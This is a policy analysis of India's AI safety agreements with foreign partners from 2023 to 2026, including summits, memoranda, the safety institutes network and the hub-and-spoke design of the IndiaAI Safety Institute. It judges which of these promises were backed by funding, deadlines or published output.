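# India's technical AI safety cooperation with foreign partners: what was announced and what was delivered

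## What counts as technical cooperation on AI safety, and as delivery

Technical cooperation on AI safety is joint work by two or more countries to find, measure or reduce the risks of AI systems. Governments do this by testing models together, running joint research projects, sharing data, or lending each other staff. Since 2023 India has signed many memoranda and joint statements on artificial intelligence with foreign partners, and several mention safe or trustworthy AI. Judging whether any work followed requires first agreeing on what would count as work.

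### Models, evaluations and institutes

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024) quotes the British definition, which covers models that "match or exceed the capabilities of current advanced models". Last year's frontier model may therefore not be one today.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Testers write a set of tasks, run the model on them, and score the answers using a fixed rule, human graders, or a second AI model. This requires computing power (or "compute"), access to the model, test data, scoring tools, and the money and agreements that keep these available. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) calls these resources evaluation infrastructure. It argues that whoever controls them has much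 of the say over what gets tested, and that a country can take part in a test without having that say.

An AI safety institute is a state-backed body that tests AI models and studies their risks. The UK set up the first in November 2023, building on a taskforce that had operated since April, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). Other governments adapted the idea. As Mohanty and Bharadwaj describe, the US put its institute inside its standards agency, Singapore designated an existing university centre, and the EU's AI Office has legal powers that the British institute lacks. The British body became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. The IndiaAI Safety Institute comes under the IndiaAI Mission.

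That mission is India's national AI programme, run by the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY). The cabinet approved it in March 2024 with a five-year budget of ₹10,371.92 crore (about ₹104 billion). The official announcement, PMIndia's *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem*, divides the programme into seven parts. Six of them cover compute (at least 10,000 graphics processors), home-grown models, datasets, applications, training and start-up finance. The seventh, Safe & Trusted AI, covers Indian-made tools, self-assessment checklists and governance guidelines. Its description doesn't mention frontier models or foreign partners.

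Much of the diplomacy has taken place at a series of summits. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) traces their history. In November 2023 the UK brought 28 countries and the EU to Bletchley Park to discuss the risks of frontier models. India and China both attended, and governments and companies agreed that states should test new models before release. At Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to link their safety institutes in a network. India was not among them, though it joined a wider ministerial statement. The Paris summit of February 2025 focused more on sustainability and inclusion, and the US and the UK declined to sign its statement. India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026, which emphasised practical uses of AI and access for developing countries. There, 92 countries endorsed a declaration that does not contain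 the word "safety". The next summit is due to take place in Geneva in 2027.

### What a signature commits anyone to

A joint statement is a text that leaders or ministers issue after a meeting to record their intentions. It seldom assigns tasks. The Ministry of External Affairs' rulebook for Indian ministries, *Guidelines/SoP on the conclusion of International Treaties in India* (2017), classifies declarations and letters of intent as non-binding.

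A memorandum of understanding (MoU) is a signed statement of what two parties intend to do together, usually without legal force and often without a budget. However, according to the ministry, Indian practice is to judge a text's legal status by its contents rather than its name. The US State Department's Office of Treaty Affairs similarly says that calling a document an MoU does not by itself make it non-binding for the United States.

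An MoU's provisions for carrying out the work are probably a better sign of seriousness than its legal force. The Indian guidelines advise against ever sending a dispute over an MoU to international adjudication, so a disappointed partner has few ways to enforce it. The ministry's template includes an action plan with a list of deliverables, a joint working group that meets preferably twice a year, and a paragraph on who pays. If the parties plan to exchange experts, they should also write down how they will choose them and how often the exchanges will run.

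A funded agreement goes further, because it ties a sum of money to a purpose. According to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note* on its safety institute, in July 2025 the institute signed a $1 million partnership with the UK AI Security Institute to fund research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. The institute has also announced an MoU with the Canadian AI company Cohere on safety research and testing. An outsider can trace the partnership's money to grants and papers, but has to wait to see what the MoU produces.

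### Four kinds of cooperation and the proof each would leave

A joint test is an evaluation that bodies from two or more countries design, run or report together. A report naming those bodies is proof that it took place. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), for example, describes a test by nine members of the international network of safety institutes. They tested AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. Singapore's institute led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK's led on cybersecurity. In the Singapore strand, testers ran two models as agents in nine languages. Two other models judged the results, and people then annotated them.

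Taking part can mean different things. Adan and colleagues coded what each member did in the network's three published tests. For the agents test, Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and annotated data in Kiswahili, but no document shows Kenya running a model. No document shows Canada running one either, so a lack of money can't be the whole explanation. The network also tested models in Telugu and Hindi without any Indian member institution, so the Telugu chapter in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) is not evidence that India cooperated.

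Proof of joint research is a funded project with named institutions on both sides, or a paper with authors from both. MeitY sometimes publishes this kind of detail. *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024), the ministry's written answer to Parliament, names eight responsible-AI projects and their hosts, including one at the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur on machine unlearning (making a model forget part of what it learned). All the hosts are Indian and no foreign institution is listed with them, so the list documents domestic research rather than cooperation.

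Data sharing covers more than datasets. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, sorts what the two institutes might share with the rest of the network, largely by the harm a leak could do. Evaluation standards, definitions of an AI incident and testing software can go to everyone by default. Detailed test methods, and results for models already on the market, need a decision each time. Results that predate a model's release, access to unreleased models, and company secrets such as model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) should go at most to specific trusted allies. Proof of sharing would be a dataset, a tool or a set of results with a named sender and a named recipient. Software that anybody can download would not count, since India could use it without an agreement.

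Staff exchange means that someone from one country's institute or ministry works for a time inside the other's. Proof would be a named secondee, or at least a named post with a host and dates. A delegation visiting for two days of meetings would not count as staff exchange.

### The stages of delivery

A promise can be partly kept, so a yes or no would lose information. Suppose that India and an invented country, Norland, promise in a joint statement to test whether chatbots will help a fraudster in Hindi and Norlandic.

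| Stage | What has happened to the Norland promise | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | The two prime ministers issue the joint statement | The text |
| Machinery set up | The two institutes name a working group and agree who pays | Terms of reference, a budget line, names |
| Activity under way | Both teams have written prompts and started running models on them | A dated account of the work from either institute |
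| Output published | A report appears with the method, the results and both institutes' names | The report |

Some cases don't clearly match one row. If the working group meets twice and the two governments announce that talks were productive, the promise stays at "machinery set up", because nobody has tested anything. If Norland's institute publishes Hindi results on its own, that is an output but not a joint one, so the promise's status doesn't change. A joint report counts as "output published" even if neither government ever announced a working group.

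The scale measures how far a promise has progressed, not how valuable the work is. A thin report on twenty prompts reaches the last stage, while a serious two-year study may spend most of that time one stage earlier.

### What each kind of record can show

Published outputs rank highest, since a test report or a co-authored paper is the work itself, and outsiders can check it. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's AI safety institute on the website of its parent ministry, ISED, lists what a test report needs: the purpose, the method, the exact model and settings, and the uncertainty. Uncertainty is easy to leave out, but it matters when comparing models. A model that gets 83 of 100 questions right has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, so another that gets 87 right may be no better.

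Partners' own reports come next. When a foreign institute's account of what it did matches the Indian one, the two together are much stronger evidence than either alone. Some of these reports are very exact. For example, the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) identifies the AI Office as one of three network members that ran the agent evaluations on cybersecurity.

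Parliamentary answers rank below these because their quality varies. *Mission to Achieve Viksit Bharat 2047* (2024), an answer from India's Ministry of External Affairs on agreements from the prime minister's foreign visits, gives 80% physical and 75% financial progress for a digital training centre in Bangladesh. The same answer covers six agreements with Saudi Arabia from October 2019. Five years later, the ministry listed all six as "Under discussion/at various stages of implementation", which could describe an abandoned agreement or a nearly completed one. For a MeitY memorandum with the French economy ministry on digital technologies, it gave an expected benefit but no status. The ministry also described its list of agreements for projects inside India as illustrative, so nothing can be inferred from an agreement's absence from that list.

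Budget papers show what a government set aside, not what it spent. When a member of Parliament asked in December 2024 how much of the IndiaAI money each part of the mission had used, MeitY gave the allocations, including ₹20.46 crore for Safe & Trusted AI, and a list of actions, but no spending figures. Budgets are more useful for ruling out large projects. A programme with no money for a large testing laboratory has probably not built one, but two institutes could run a modest joint test with staff they already pay.

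Press releases, and the news stories that repeat them, rank last as evidence. They are good evidence that somebody announced something on a particular day, but readers need to check the verbs before inferring more. For example, the news agency ANI, in *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026), reported that 93.18 lakh GPU hours (about 9.3 million hours of processor time) had been "sanctioned". This means projects had permission to use that much time, which is a separate figure from how much they used.

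### When silence means something

If a search of all these records finds no trace of a promised project, the strength of that evidence against delivery depends on how likely the work would have been to leave a trace. If that probability is *p* and the odds were even before the search, the chance that the work happened is (1 − *p*)/(2 − *p*). If partners publish nine in ten such projects, finding no trace lowers the chance from 50% to about 9%. If they publish two in ten, it falls only to about 44%. These figures are invented, but both high and low publication rates occur.

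Some of the work is confidential for good reasons. ISED advises evaluators to withhold datasets on weapons and cyberattacks, methods for breaking a model's safeguards, and test questions that developers could train on, and to share sensitive findings only with trusted parties such as certain governments. Thurnherr adds that an institute that leaks a company's secrets may lose that company's cooperation. The template confidentiality clause from India's Ministry of External Affairs would bar either side from giving exchanged information to third parties without written consent. Indian ministries must also report every year on the progress of their agreements, but to the foreign ministry rather than the public. Records of delivery can therefore exist that no outsider has seen.

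The network published all three of the joint tests that Adan and colleagues coded, and the European Commission published its own notice on its part in one of them. Where secrecy applies, it usually covers the contents of the work, not the fact that it happened. Even for dangerous material, ISED wants evaluators to outline the dataset and the set-up. The absence of a public record is therefore fairly strong evidence that no joint test took place, but hardly any evidence that no pre-release results were exchanged. Staff exchange falls in between, since a single secondee may leave no trace beyond a line in a CV.

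"No public record found" means that a search of named sources, up to a stated date, turned up no sign of delivery. It doesn't mean that nothing happened. A claim that something did *not* happen requires a record that shows it, such as an official denial or a complete list without India on it. Such a list exists for the network's membership. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) gives the ten members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

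## What India's agreements with foreign partners promise

Between January 2023 and November 2026, at least ten documents set out plans for India to work on AI with the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada, Australia or Sweden. Only one is a memorandum of understanding; the rest are joint statements, fact sheets, a declaration, a statement of intent and a ministry's overview of a programme. Eight of the ten mention safe, secure or trustworthy AI, usually in one phrase of a document mostly about other things.

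### The United States, from benchmarks to infrastructure

The oldest of these texts is the White House fact sheet *United States and India Elevate Strategic Partnership* (2023). It came from the first meeting of the US–India initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET), which the two countries' national security advisers led on 31 January 2023. President Biden and Prime Minister Modi had announced the initiative in May 2022. The fact sheet covers jet engines, chips, space, telecoms and AI, and includes a plan to develop "common standards and benchmarks for trustworthy AI". A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, so the plan could have led to shared tests. But the item names no agency on either side, whereas a nearby item on research partnerships names the US National Science Foundation. The two National Security Councils were to coordinate all the work and deliver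 results before a second meeting in New Delhi later in 2023.

Some of this looseness may have been deliberate. In *What is the United States-India Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET)?*, Chaudhuri (2023) described iCET as several streams of cooperation and warned against expecting a single deal from it.

The second meeting took place in June 2024, after an interim review the previous December. The White House's fact sheet, *The United States and India Continue to Chart an Ambitious Course* (2024), covers AI in the same section as quantum technology and supercomputing. It doesn't list the standards and benchmarks of 2023 as finished, continuing or dropped. It does list plans for the two governments to spend over $90 million in five years on a joint research institute for chips, farming, energy and health, and nearly $5 million on a first round of research projects, some of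 them in machine learning. It also lists $410,000 for an 18-month activity to add open telecoms networks to Indian training courses. Since the fact sheet includes a figure for a project that small, the lack of one for benchmarks suggests that the governments had not agreed on a benchmark project.

The initiative seems to have changed its name under President Trump, as The Wire's *What key issues are dropped from India-US joint statement* noted. On 13 February 2025 he and Modi launched TRUST ("Transforming the Relationship Utilizing Strategic Technology"). The joint statement (PMINDIA, 2025) has no clause on AI safety, but it contains the most checkable AI promise in any of the ten texts. By the end of 2025, the two governments and private companies would produce a roadmap, with milestones, on what was holding back the financing, construction, powering and connection of large American-made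 AI infrastructure in India. The leaders also promised to address "the protections and controls necessary to protect these technologies", which in context means keeping chips and know-how out of the wrong hands, rather than protecting people from what a model might do.

Two more texts followed at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. Through one of them, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries cooperating on AI supply chains. The group's founding text, the *Pax Silica Declaration* published by the Government of Lithuania, states in general terms that "trustworthy systems are essential" to security and prosperity. News On AIR's *MEA calls Pax Silica Declaration and India-US AI Opportunity Partnership a milestone* (2026) reports that India's foreign ministry valued the signing for its benefits to supply chains, minerals, "trusted compute" and innovation.

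The second text, the India–US AI Opportunity Partnership, is a bilateral addendum to that declaration. NDTV's *India, US unveil ambitious AI pact to shape global tech order* says it focuses on the physical basis of AI, such as minerals, energy and chip-making. Lokmat Times' *Aim to champion pro-growth regulatory environment that fosters AI innovation* quotes a passage in which the two governments want rules that let companies "test, deploy, and scale rapidly". Testing here is a step companies take in bringing a product to market, and the governments' stated concern is that regulation shouldn't slow it down. *US & India Forge AI Alliance, Reject "Paralysis of Fear" Politics* reports that the text also calls for moving "beyond the paralysis of fear".

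### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, India signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity with nine other members of Pax Silica: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) gives the terms, based on a US State Department press release. The State Department uses the term "Super Intelligence", or SI, where IANS's *India, Australia sign AI security declaration amid growing competition over advanced tech* (2026) uses "AI".

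The signatories agreed to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. Sensitive technologies are the goods, software, materials and know-how that AI supply chains need and that a hostile state could gain from stealing. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy networks, communications and the digital platforms that coordinate them. The signatories also want to reduce their dependence on concentrated suppliers and enforce their existing technology protection rules more strictly.

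To carry this out, they proposed five working groups, on innovation-friendly policy, adoption of AI across the economy, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and "SI security and resilience". Only the last is an obvious opening for safety work. It would probably focus on theft, sabotage and hostile control of supplies, because that is what "security" nearly always refers to in the rest of the declaration. The group could still compare how laboratories protect model weights, which would reduce the risk of somebody stealing a dangerous model, and it might eventually discuss testing models for hacking ability.

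The signatories didn't settle how to fund or carry out their commitments, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). The closest thing to funding is a separate $250 million fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains, which the State Department said in March 2026 it intended to create. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission are expected to join, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Joins US-Led Pact on AI Supply Chains* (2026), so membership may grow before the groups do any work. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* reports that critics had already found Pax Silica non-binding and unfocused, though Bean still sees it as well placed for its purpose.

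### The United Kingdom, Canada and Sweden

India and the UK launched their Technology Security Initiative in 2024, when the British foreign secretary David Lammy visited India. A year later they announced plans for a joint AI centre "to promote trusted AI innovations", according to ANI's *India, UK mark one year of Tech Security Initiative* (2025). "Trusted AI" could cover the testing of frontier models, which the British AI Security Institute does, or a start-up's work on reliable crop forecasts. ANI's report gives no host, opening date or budget for the centre. It does list £7 million for joint telecoms research and £1.8 million for the second phase of a project to monitor supplies of critical minerals, which also gets a satellite campus at a mining school in Dhanbad.

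Canada's promises are more practical and mostly about applications. Prime Minister Mark Carney and Modi issued a joint statement on 2 March 2026, during Carney's visit to Delhi (PMINDIA, 2026). The two countries plan to explore AI for space and earth observation, for diagnosing patients in remote regions, and for predicting surges in electricity demand. Indian engineers would get work placements at Canadian AI research institutes. Safety is covered only by a promise of "policy and regulatory exchanges to advance AI sovereignty, inclusivity, access and trustworthiness". Other parts of the statement are much more specific. About 300 Indian undergraduates a year would do research placements at Canadian universities, and more than 85 Canadian graduate students and researchers from 11 institutions would travel to India.

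The Swedish text is a February 2026 statement of intent between the IndiaAI Mission and Business Sweden, which promotes Swedish trade and investment. They will set up a Sweden–India "corridor" of conferences, workshops, field visits and meetings between companies, investors and researchers, according to AI Spectrum India (2026). The aim is to develop and deploy AI "while addressing associated risks", but none of the listed activities deals with those risks.

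### Ten texts compared

The table gives the wording in each text that comes closest to addressing safety, along with any responsible party, deadline or funding attached to it. The wording for the UK, Sweden and the San Francisco Declaration comes from press accounts, and the wording for the Australia–Canada–India memorandum comes from an official overview. The original texts may include details that these accounts omit.

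| Partner | Date | Instrument | Safety wording | Responsible body | Deadline | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 31 Jan 2023 | iCET fact sheet | "common standards and benchmarks for trustworthy AI" | Both National Security Councils, for all topics | Next meeting, later in 2023, for all topics | None for AI standards |
| United States | 17 June 2024 | Second iCET fact sheet | None | None for AI safety | None for AI | Over $90m and nearly $5m for research; none for safety |
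| United States | 13 Feb 2025 | Joint statement launching TRUST | None | Both governments with industry, for infrastructure | Infrastructure roadmap by end of 2025 | No public money for AI |
| United Kingdom | 24 July 2025 | Statement on the Technology Security Initiative of 2024 | "trusted AI innovations" | None | None | None for the AI centre; £7m for telecoms, £1.8m for minerals |
| Japan | Jan 2026 | Overview of the AI Cooperation Initiative of August 2025 | "realization of a trustworthy AI ecosystem" | Japan's economy ministry | None | None |
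| Sweden | Feb 2026 | Statement of intent | "while addressing associated risks" | IndiaAI Mission and Business Sweden | None | None |
| Canada | 2 March 2026 | Joint statement | "AI sovereignty, inclusivity, access and trustworthiness" | None | None for AI | None for AI |
| Japan | 2 July 2026 | Joint statement on AI | "AI model evaluation, capability assessment, guidelines, tools, and benchmarks" | "Relevant institutions" | None for evaluation; 500 AI professionals by 2030 | None |
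| Australia and Canada | 2026 | Memorandum of understanding | "AI risks and mitigations" | Joint working group under three departments | None | None |
| United States and eight others | 15 Nov 2026 | San Francisco Declaration | "SI security and resilience" | A proposed working group | None | None |

None of the ten texts names an AI safety institute. Only the Japanese statement of July 2026 includes the evaluation of AI models among its subjects, and no text commits anyone to a particular test. Only the American fact sheet of 2024 and the British statement of 2025 attach public money to technology cooperation, and neither allocates any of it to AI safety. Two texts set a date for an AI task (the TRUST roadmap and Japan's target for recruiting professionals), but neither date is for safety work specifically. On a generous reading, the 2023 benchmarks also had a date, because officials were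 supposed to deliver on everything before the next meeting.

The totals cover only these ten texts. They leave out the two Pax Silica texts of February 2026, the work of the EU–India Trade and Technology Council, and any agreements with France, Germany, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

This test may be too strict for documents that leaders sign, since even a declaration devoted to safety can fail parts of it. On 9 November 2026, six days before the San Francisco signing, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, reproduced in full by Government.nl (2026). It has no budget or deadline, but the signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. They also agreed to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and planned a public repository for them, which outsiders can check for. The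 international network of safety institutes was given a role in making results comparable. Japan, Canada and the UK signed, as did Bahrain and Sierra Leone, so a large AI industry was not a condition of signing. India and the United States did not sign, but it is unclear from the list of signatories whether they were invited.

### The Japanese statement of July 2026

The first of Japan's two sets of promises is the Japan–India AI Cooperation Initiative, which the two countries launched in August 2025. *Japan–India AI Cooperation Initiative* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, divides it into joint AI products, governance, skills and infrastructure, and lists a Japanese ministry or agency for each item. The economy ministry, METI, is listed for language models and the "trustworthy AI ecosystem". The communications ministry, the foreign ministry and the Cabinet Secretariat share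 the work on international rules. This is better than most of the other texts, because a Japanese legislator would know which minister to ask about each item. But the governance items cover participation in international forums and rule-making, not testing, and the document lists no Indian office for them.

A regular AI Strategic Dialogue between the two governments, meant to turn the list into priorities, first met in April 2026. The prime ministers then adopted a joint statement on AI, which Digital Policy Alert's *Prime Ministers of Japan and India adopted joint statement* (2026) dates to 2 July.

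The *Japan–India Joint Statement on cooperation in the field of artificial intelligence*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has the strongest safety language of the ten texts. Its opening section deals with governance, safety and cybersecurity, and much of it endorses work under way elsewhere. The leaders reaffirmed the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of international principles and codes of conduct for advanced AI that Japan has promoted. They also highlighted a guidance note from a working group on safe and trusted AI at the New Delhi summit, which Japan co-chaired.

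The next clause, on evaluating models, is worded more weakly than those around it. The leaders "decided" to coordinate more closely in bodies such as the G20 and the OECD, and to strengthen cooperation on AI-enabled cybersecurity and the security of AI systems. On evaluation, they only "emphasized the need" to strengthen cooperation and "encouraged relevant institutions to explore cooperation" through the Trusted AI Commons, a platform for sharing tools, benchmarks and good practice that came out of the New Delhi summit. This wording does not commit either country to cooperate on evaluation. Japan and India each have a safety institute that would be an obvious choice for this work, but the statement mentions neither.

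The clause could still lead to a useful joint test. For example, the two institutes could write a benchmark in Japanese and Hindi, run the same models on it, and publish the results on the platform under both names. The clause could also lead to each side just uploading tools it had already built.

In a separate clause on frontier models and hacking, the two prime ministers recognised that the most capable models can help both defenders and attackers. They said that arrangements for the "evaluation, controlled release and trusted access" of such systems should depend on the level of risk and take account of the "legitimate cyber-defense needs of responsible partners". Under trusted access, a developer lets selected users, such as national cyber agencies, use a model that it withholds from the public. The prime ministers can't grant such access to models that others develop, and they name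 no developer. The clause reads mostly like a request that India and Japan be given trusted access.

If developers or their governments agreed, Indian and Japanese agencies could use a restricted model to find security flaws in power grids and banking systems before attackers did. They might also measure the model's hacking ability together and share their results. But trusted access doesn't require a country to evaluate the model. An agency that used it only to patch its own software would satisfy the clause, and would learn more about the software than about the model.

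The next section of the statement is more specific. It lists three agreements: one on language-model research between the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, the BharatGen Technology Foundation and Japan's National Institute of Informatics; one on AI technology between the companies Sarvam and Preferred Networks; and one between IndiaAI and METI to support AI developers. The Japanese copy has a "[P]" after each agreement. The Indian copy, PMINDIA's *India-Japan Joint Statement on cooperation in the field of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, does not. The mark probably stands for "pending" and was left over from a draft written before the agreements were signed.

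The same section repeats the goal of bringing 500 highly skilled AI professionals from India to Japan by 2030. This goal can be checked because it has a number and a deadline. It would not count as a safety staff exchange, though, because it runs in one direction and involves neither country's safety institute. The leaders also decided to "jointly assess potential opportunities and vulnerabilities" across AI technology, but this refers to assessing data centres, processors and chips from an economic-security perspective rather than to testing.

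### The Australia–Canada–India memorandum

The prime ministers of Australia, Canada and India announced the Australia–Canada–India Technology and Innovation Partnership in November 2025. The founding text, PMINDIA's *Joint statement*, emphasizes green energy and supply chains, including critical minerals. The memorandum that followed in 2026 puts AI first. The *Overview of the memorandum of understanding* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, names that department, Canada's Department of Industry and India's MeitY as responsible. They will exchange knowledge on eleven subjects. Four concern AI: adoption and skills, start-ups and investment, policy and regulation, and "AI risks and mitigations". The other seven range from semiconductors to robots.

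A joint working group will implement the memorandum. According to the overview, it will "develop implementation mechanisms, identify priority activities and guide cooperation". The Indian foreign ministry's template recommends this kind of mechanism, and most of the other texts lack one. But the three governments have left the choice of tasks to the group, so its members could put start-ups and chips first and comply with the memorandum for years without doing anything on risk.

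"AI risks and mitigations" could cover as little as a seminar on chatbot scams or an exchange of lists of AI incidents. It could also cover more demanding work. For example, the three safety institutes could write test questions about fraud in Punjabi, which many people speak in all three countries, and run the same models on them. Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Operationalizing the Australia–Canada–India Technology and Innovation Partnership* proposes similar work, with joint safety testing and benchmarking among the institutes. Canada set up its institute in 2024, and Australia and India set up theirs in 2025. The foundation presents joint testing as an opportunity and doesn't report that anyone has agreed to it.

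Two of the three partners, Australia and Canada, have a bilateral memorandum on AI safety that is much more specific than their agreement with India, which covers the subject in four words. According to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the memorandum covers exchanges of information on "risks, methods, tools and evaluations", joint research on reducing the risks of advanced systems, and support for recognised practices in evaluation. Australia's Minister for Industry and Innovation described it as an agreement between the two countries' safety institutes that includes talent exchange.

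Perhaps the departments wanted a broad framework first and expected the institutes to add detail later. The Canadian and Indian institutes both come under departments that signed the trilateral memorandum, so adding the institutes would be simple. Or India may have preferred to talk about applications. The Asia Pacific Foundation's comparison suggests this, because Canada and Australia agreed on model evaluation with each other but on medical diagnosis, work placements and energy grids with India. The wording alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

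### Clauses without an owner or a date

The work on "AI risks and mitigations" has no due date, so it can never be late. If a member of India's Parliament asked MeitY in 2028 what became of it, the ministry could reply that the working group was discussing it, and that answer might still be true in 2032. The TRUST roadmap, by contrast, was due by the end of 2025 and was supposed to contain milestones, so readers knew what document to look for and when it was overdue.

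Finding no published work is also weaker evidence of non-delivery when a promise has no date. The earlier example, in which a fruitless search cut the chance of delivery from 50% to about 9%, assumed that the work was due before the search. If the project instead has no deadline and is equally likely to finish at any time over five years, only a fifth of such projects would be complete after one year. Even if partners publish nine in ten completed projects, the chance of finding a trace would be 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.18. With these invented numbers, finding nothing after a year would lower the chance that the project will be done within the five years only from 50% to about 45%.

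Failing to name a responsible institution causes a different problem. If "relevant institutions" are to explore cooperation, MeitY and every other ministry can truthfully say they have no project, each assuming that the job belongs to someone else. Officials can also claim success too easily. If a Japanese professor and an Indian company published a paper on benchmarks that they would have written anyway, officials could present it as a result of the joint statement, and nobody could show that they were wrong because nobody knows which institutions the leaders meant.

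It is unclear when the trilateral memorandum was signed. Digital Policy Alert's *Australia, Canada and India signed memorandum of understanding* (2026) dates the signing to 10 July 2026, the day Australia published its overview. But Modi and Carney welcomed "the signing of a trilateral" memorandum in their statement of 2 March. They may have been anticipating the signing, or Australia may have announced it four months late. In a separate news item, Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources says only that the memorandum follows an agreement among the three prime ministers in March.

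Loose wording can still be reasonable, but only if somebody writes the details down afterwards. Models change quickly, and a test that leaders named in 2023 might have been too easy by 2024. Officials often need a line in a leaders' statement before they can spend time on a subject, and a working group can choose better tests than prime ministers can. In the trilateral case, the details would belong in the joint workplan on AI that Modi and Carney agreed in March 2026 to develop. A useful entry would give the safety institutes a subject to test, a person in charge in each country and a publication month.

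## The IndiaAI Safety Institute and its money

A foreign government that wanted to test AI models with India would probably turn first to the IndiaAI Safety Institute. Whether it could take part depends on who works there, what agreements they can sign and how much they can spend. The Indian government announced the institute in January 2025 and has since described it, in different documents, as launched, established, working and still being set up.

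### From a consultation to a launch

The institute began with a consultation in 2024, when the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) met companies, academics, civil society groups and international bodies to discuss what the institute should do and how it should operate. The ministry reported this in *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), a written answer of 20 December 2024 to Derek O'Brien, a member of the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament. O'Brien had asked whether the institute would be an adviser rather than a regulator, and whether the government had settled how to choose its members. The ministry described the IndiaAI Mission at length but answered neither question.

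Six weeks later the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced that the government would set up the institute. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) reports that he did so at an event that also covered more than 18,000 graphics processors, a call for proposals to build Indian foundation models, and funding for applications. Prime Minister Modi then announced the launch at the Paris summit in February 2025.

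The institute's planned role changed after the consultation. MeitY's account of the consultation describes a possible institute "to rigorously assess AI models, evaluate risks, and ensure effective safeguards". That account appears in the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), a parliamentary report based largely on ministries' written replies. By May 2025, when IndiaAI published a call for partner institutions, the mandate had four parts: research on Indian tools, benchmarks and measurement systems; India-specific guidelines and frameworks; training; and preparing the country for "next-generation AI systems". Assessing models requires benchmarks and measurement systems, but the mandate doesn't say that the institute itself will assess any models.

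One exchange with the committee suggests this was more than loose drafting. Members asked whether any authority or person in India periodically audits AI models for accuracy. MeitY replied that it had approved projects to build governance tools, that the national auditor had published a framework for auditing AI in the public sector, and that the securities regulator had issued a consultation paper. It mentioned the institute only as a centre for governance research and named nobody who audits models.

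The call for partners opened on 9 May 2025, and IndiaAI extended the deadline from 9 June to 9 July. The outcome of the selection is less clear. MeitY told the committee that the proposals were "currently under evaluation". The committee took evidence between January 2025 and January 2026 and printed this reply without a date, but the reply mentions a paper from June 2025, so it can't be older than that. The report still had this wording when it reached Parliament on 30 March 2026. Either the ministry was still choosing partners eight months after the deadline, or the committee printed an out-of-date reply.

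### The hub and its cells

The institute follows what the government calls a hub-and-spoke model, in which a central office sets and distributes the work and outside institutions carry it out.

The hub belongs to the IndiaAI Mission. A division called IndiaAI runs the Mission from within the Digital India Corporation, which comes under MeitY. The ministry says the Mission "incubates" the institute, which suggests the institute has no separate legal identity so far. Three committees oversee the Mission as a whole. A governing board makes the main decisions and reviews the programme at least once a year. A steering committee checks the finances every six months and recommends when to release money. A third committee monitors progress.

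Organisations apply to become spokes through the call for partners, saying which areas they could support. An organisation that the hub accepts sets up a dedicated "IndiaAI Safety Institute Cell" on its own premises. The hub then gives each cell a share of the work, based on its expertise and what it offered to do, and can change that share as needs change. According to IndiaAI, the cells together act as the institute's "decentralised capacity", which means that most of the technical work would take place in them.

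Universities, research bodies, government agencies, start-ups and companies may apply to become cells if they have AI expertise and the necessary infrastructure. A company or trust has to be a legal entity under Indian law, so a foreign safety institute could not become a cell. The eligibility list doesn't exclude companies that build AI models, and a cell inside such a company might test that company's products or a competitor's.

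MeitY told the committee that the institute would form partnerships with other AI safety institutes, so the institute has the remit to do so. In practice, bodies one level above it have signed India's AI agreements. IndiaAI signed a memorandum with Microsoft in January 2025, the IndiaAI Mission is the Indian party to the Swedish statement of intent, and MeitY is responsible for the memorandum with Australia and Canada. If Canada's institute wanted to test with India whether chatbots help fraudsters in Punjabi, it would probably sign with IndiaAI or MeitY.

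The hub would then pick the cells. A university in Punjab could write the questions and recruit Punjabi speakers to check the answers, while an engineering institute with more computing power ran the models. The hub would combine the results and agree on a text with Canada. A foreign laboratory could also work with an Indian university without the hub, as scientists often do, but that joint research wouldn't show that the institute functioned.

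This design suits a country with many languages and strong technical universities. India has 22 scheduled languages, and a single office in Delhi would struggle to hire testers for all of them. But the design works less well for secret material, such as results from unreleased models, because a partner would have to trust every cell that handled the material as well as the hub. The hub also still needs a competent core staff to draft the terms, judge the methods and chase late results.

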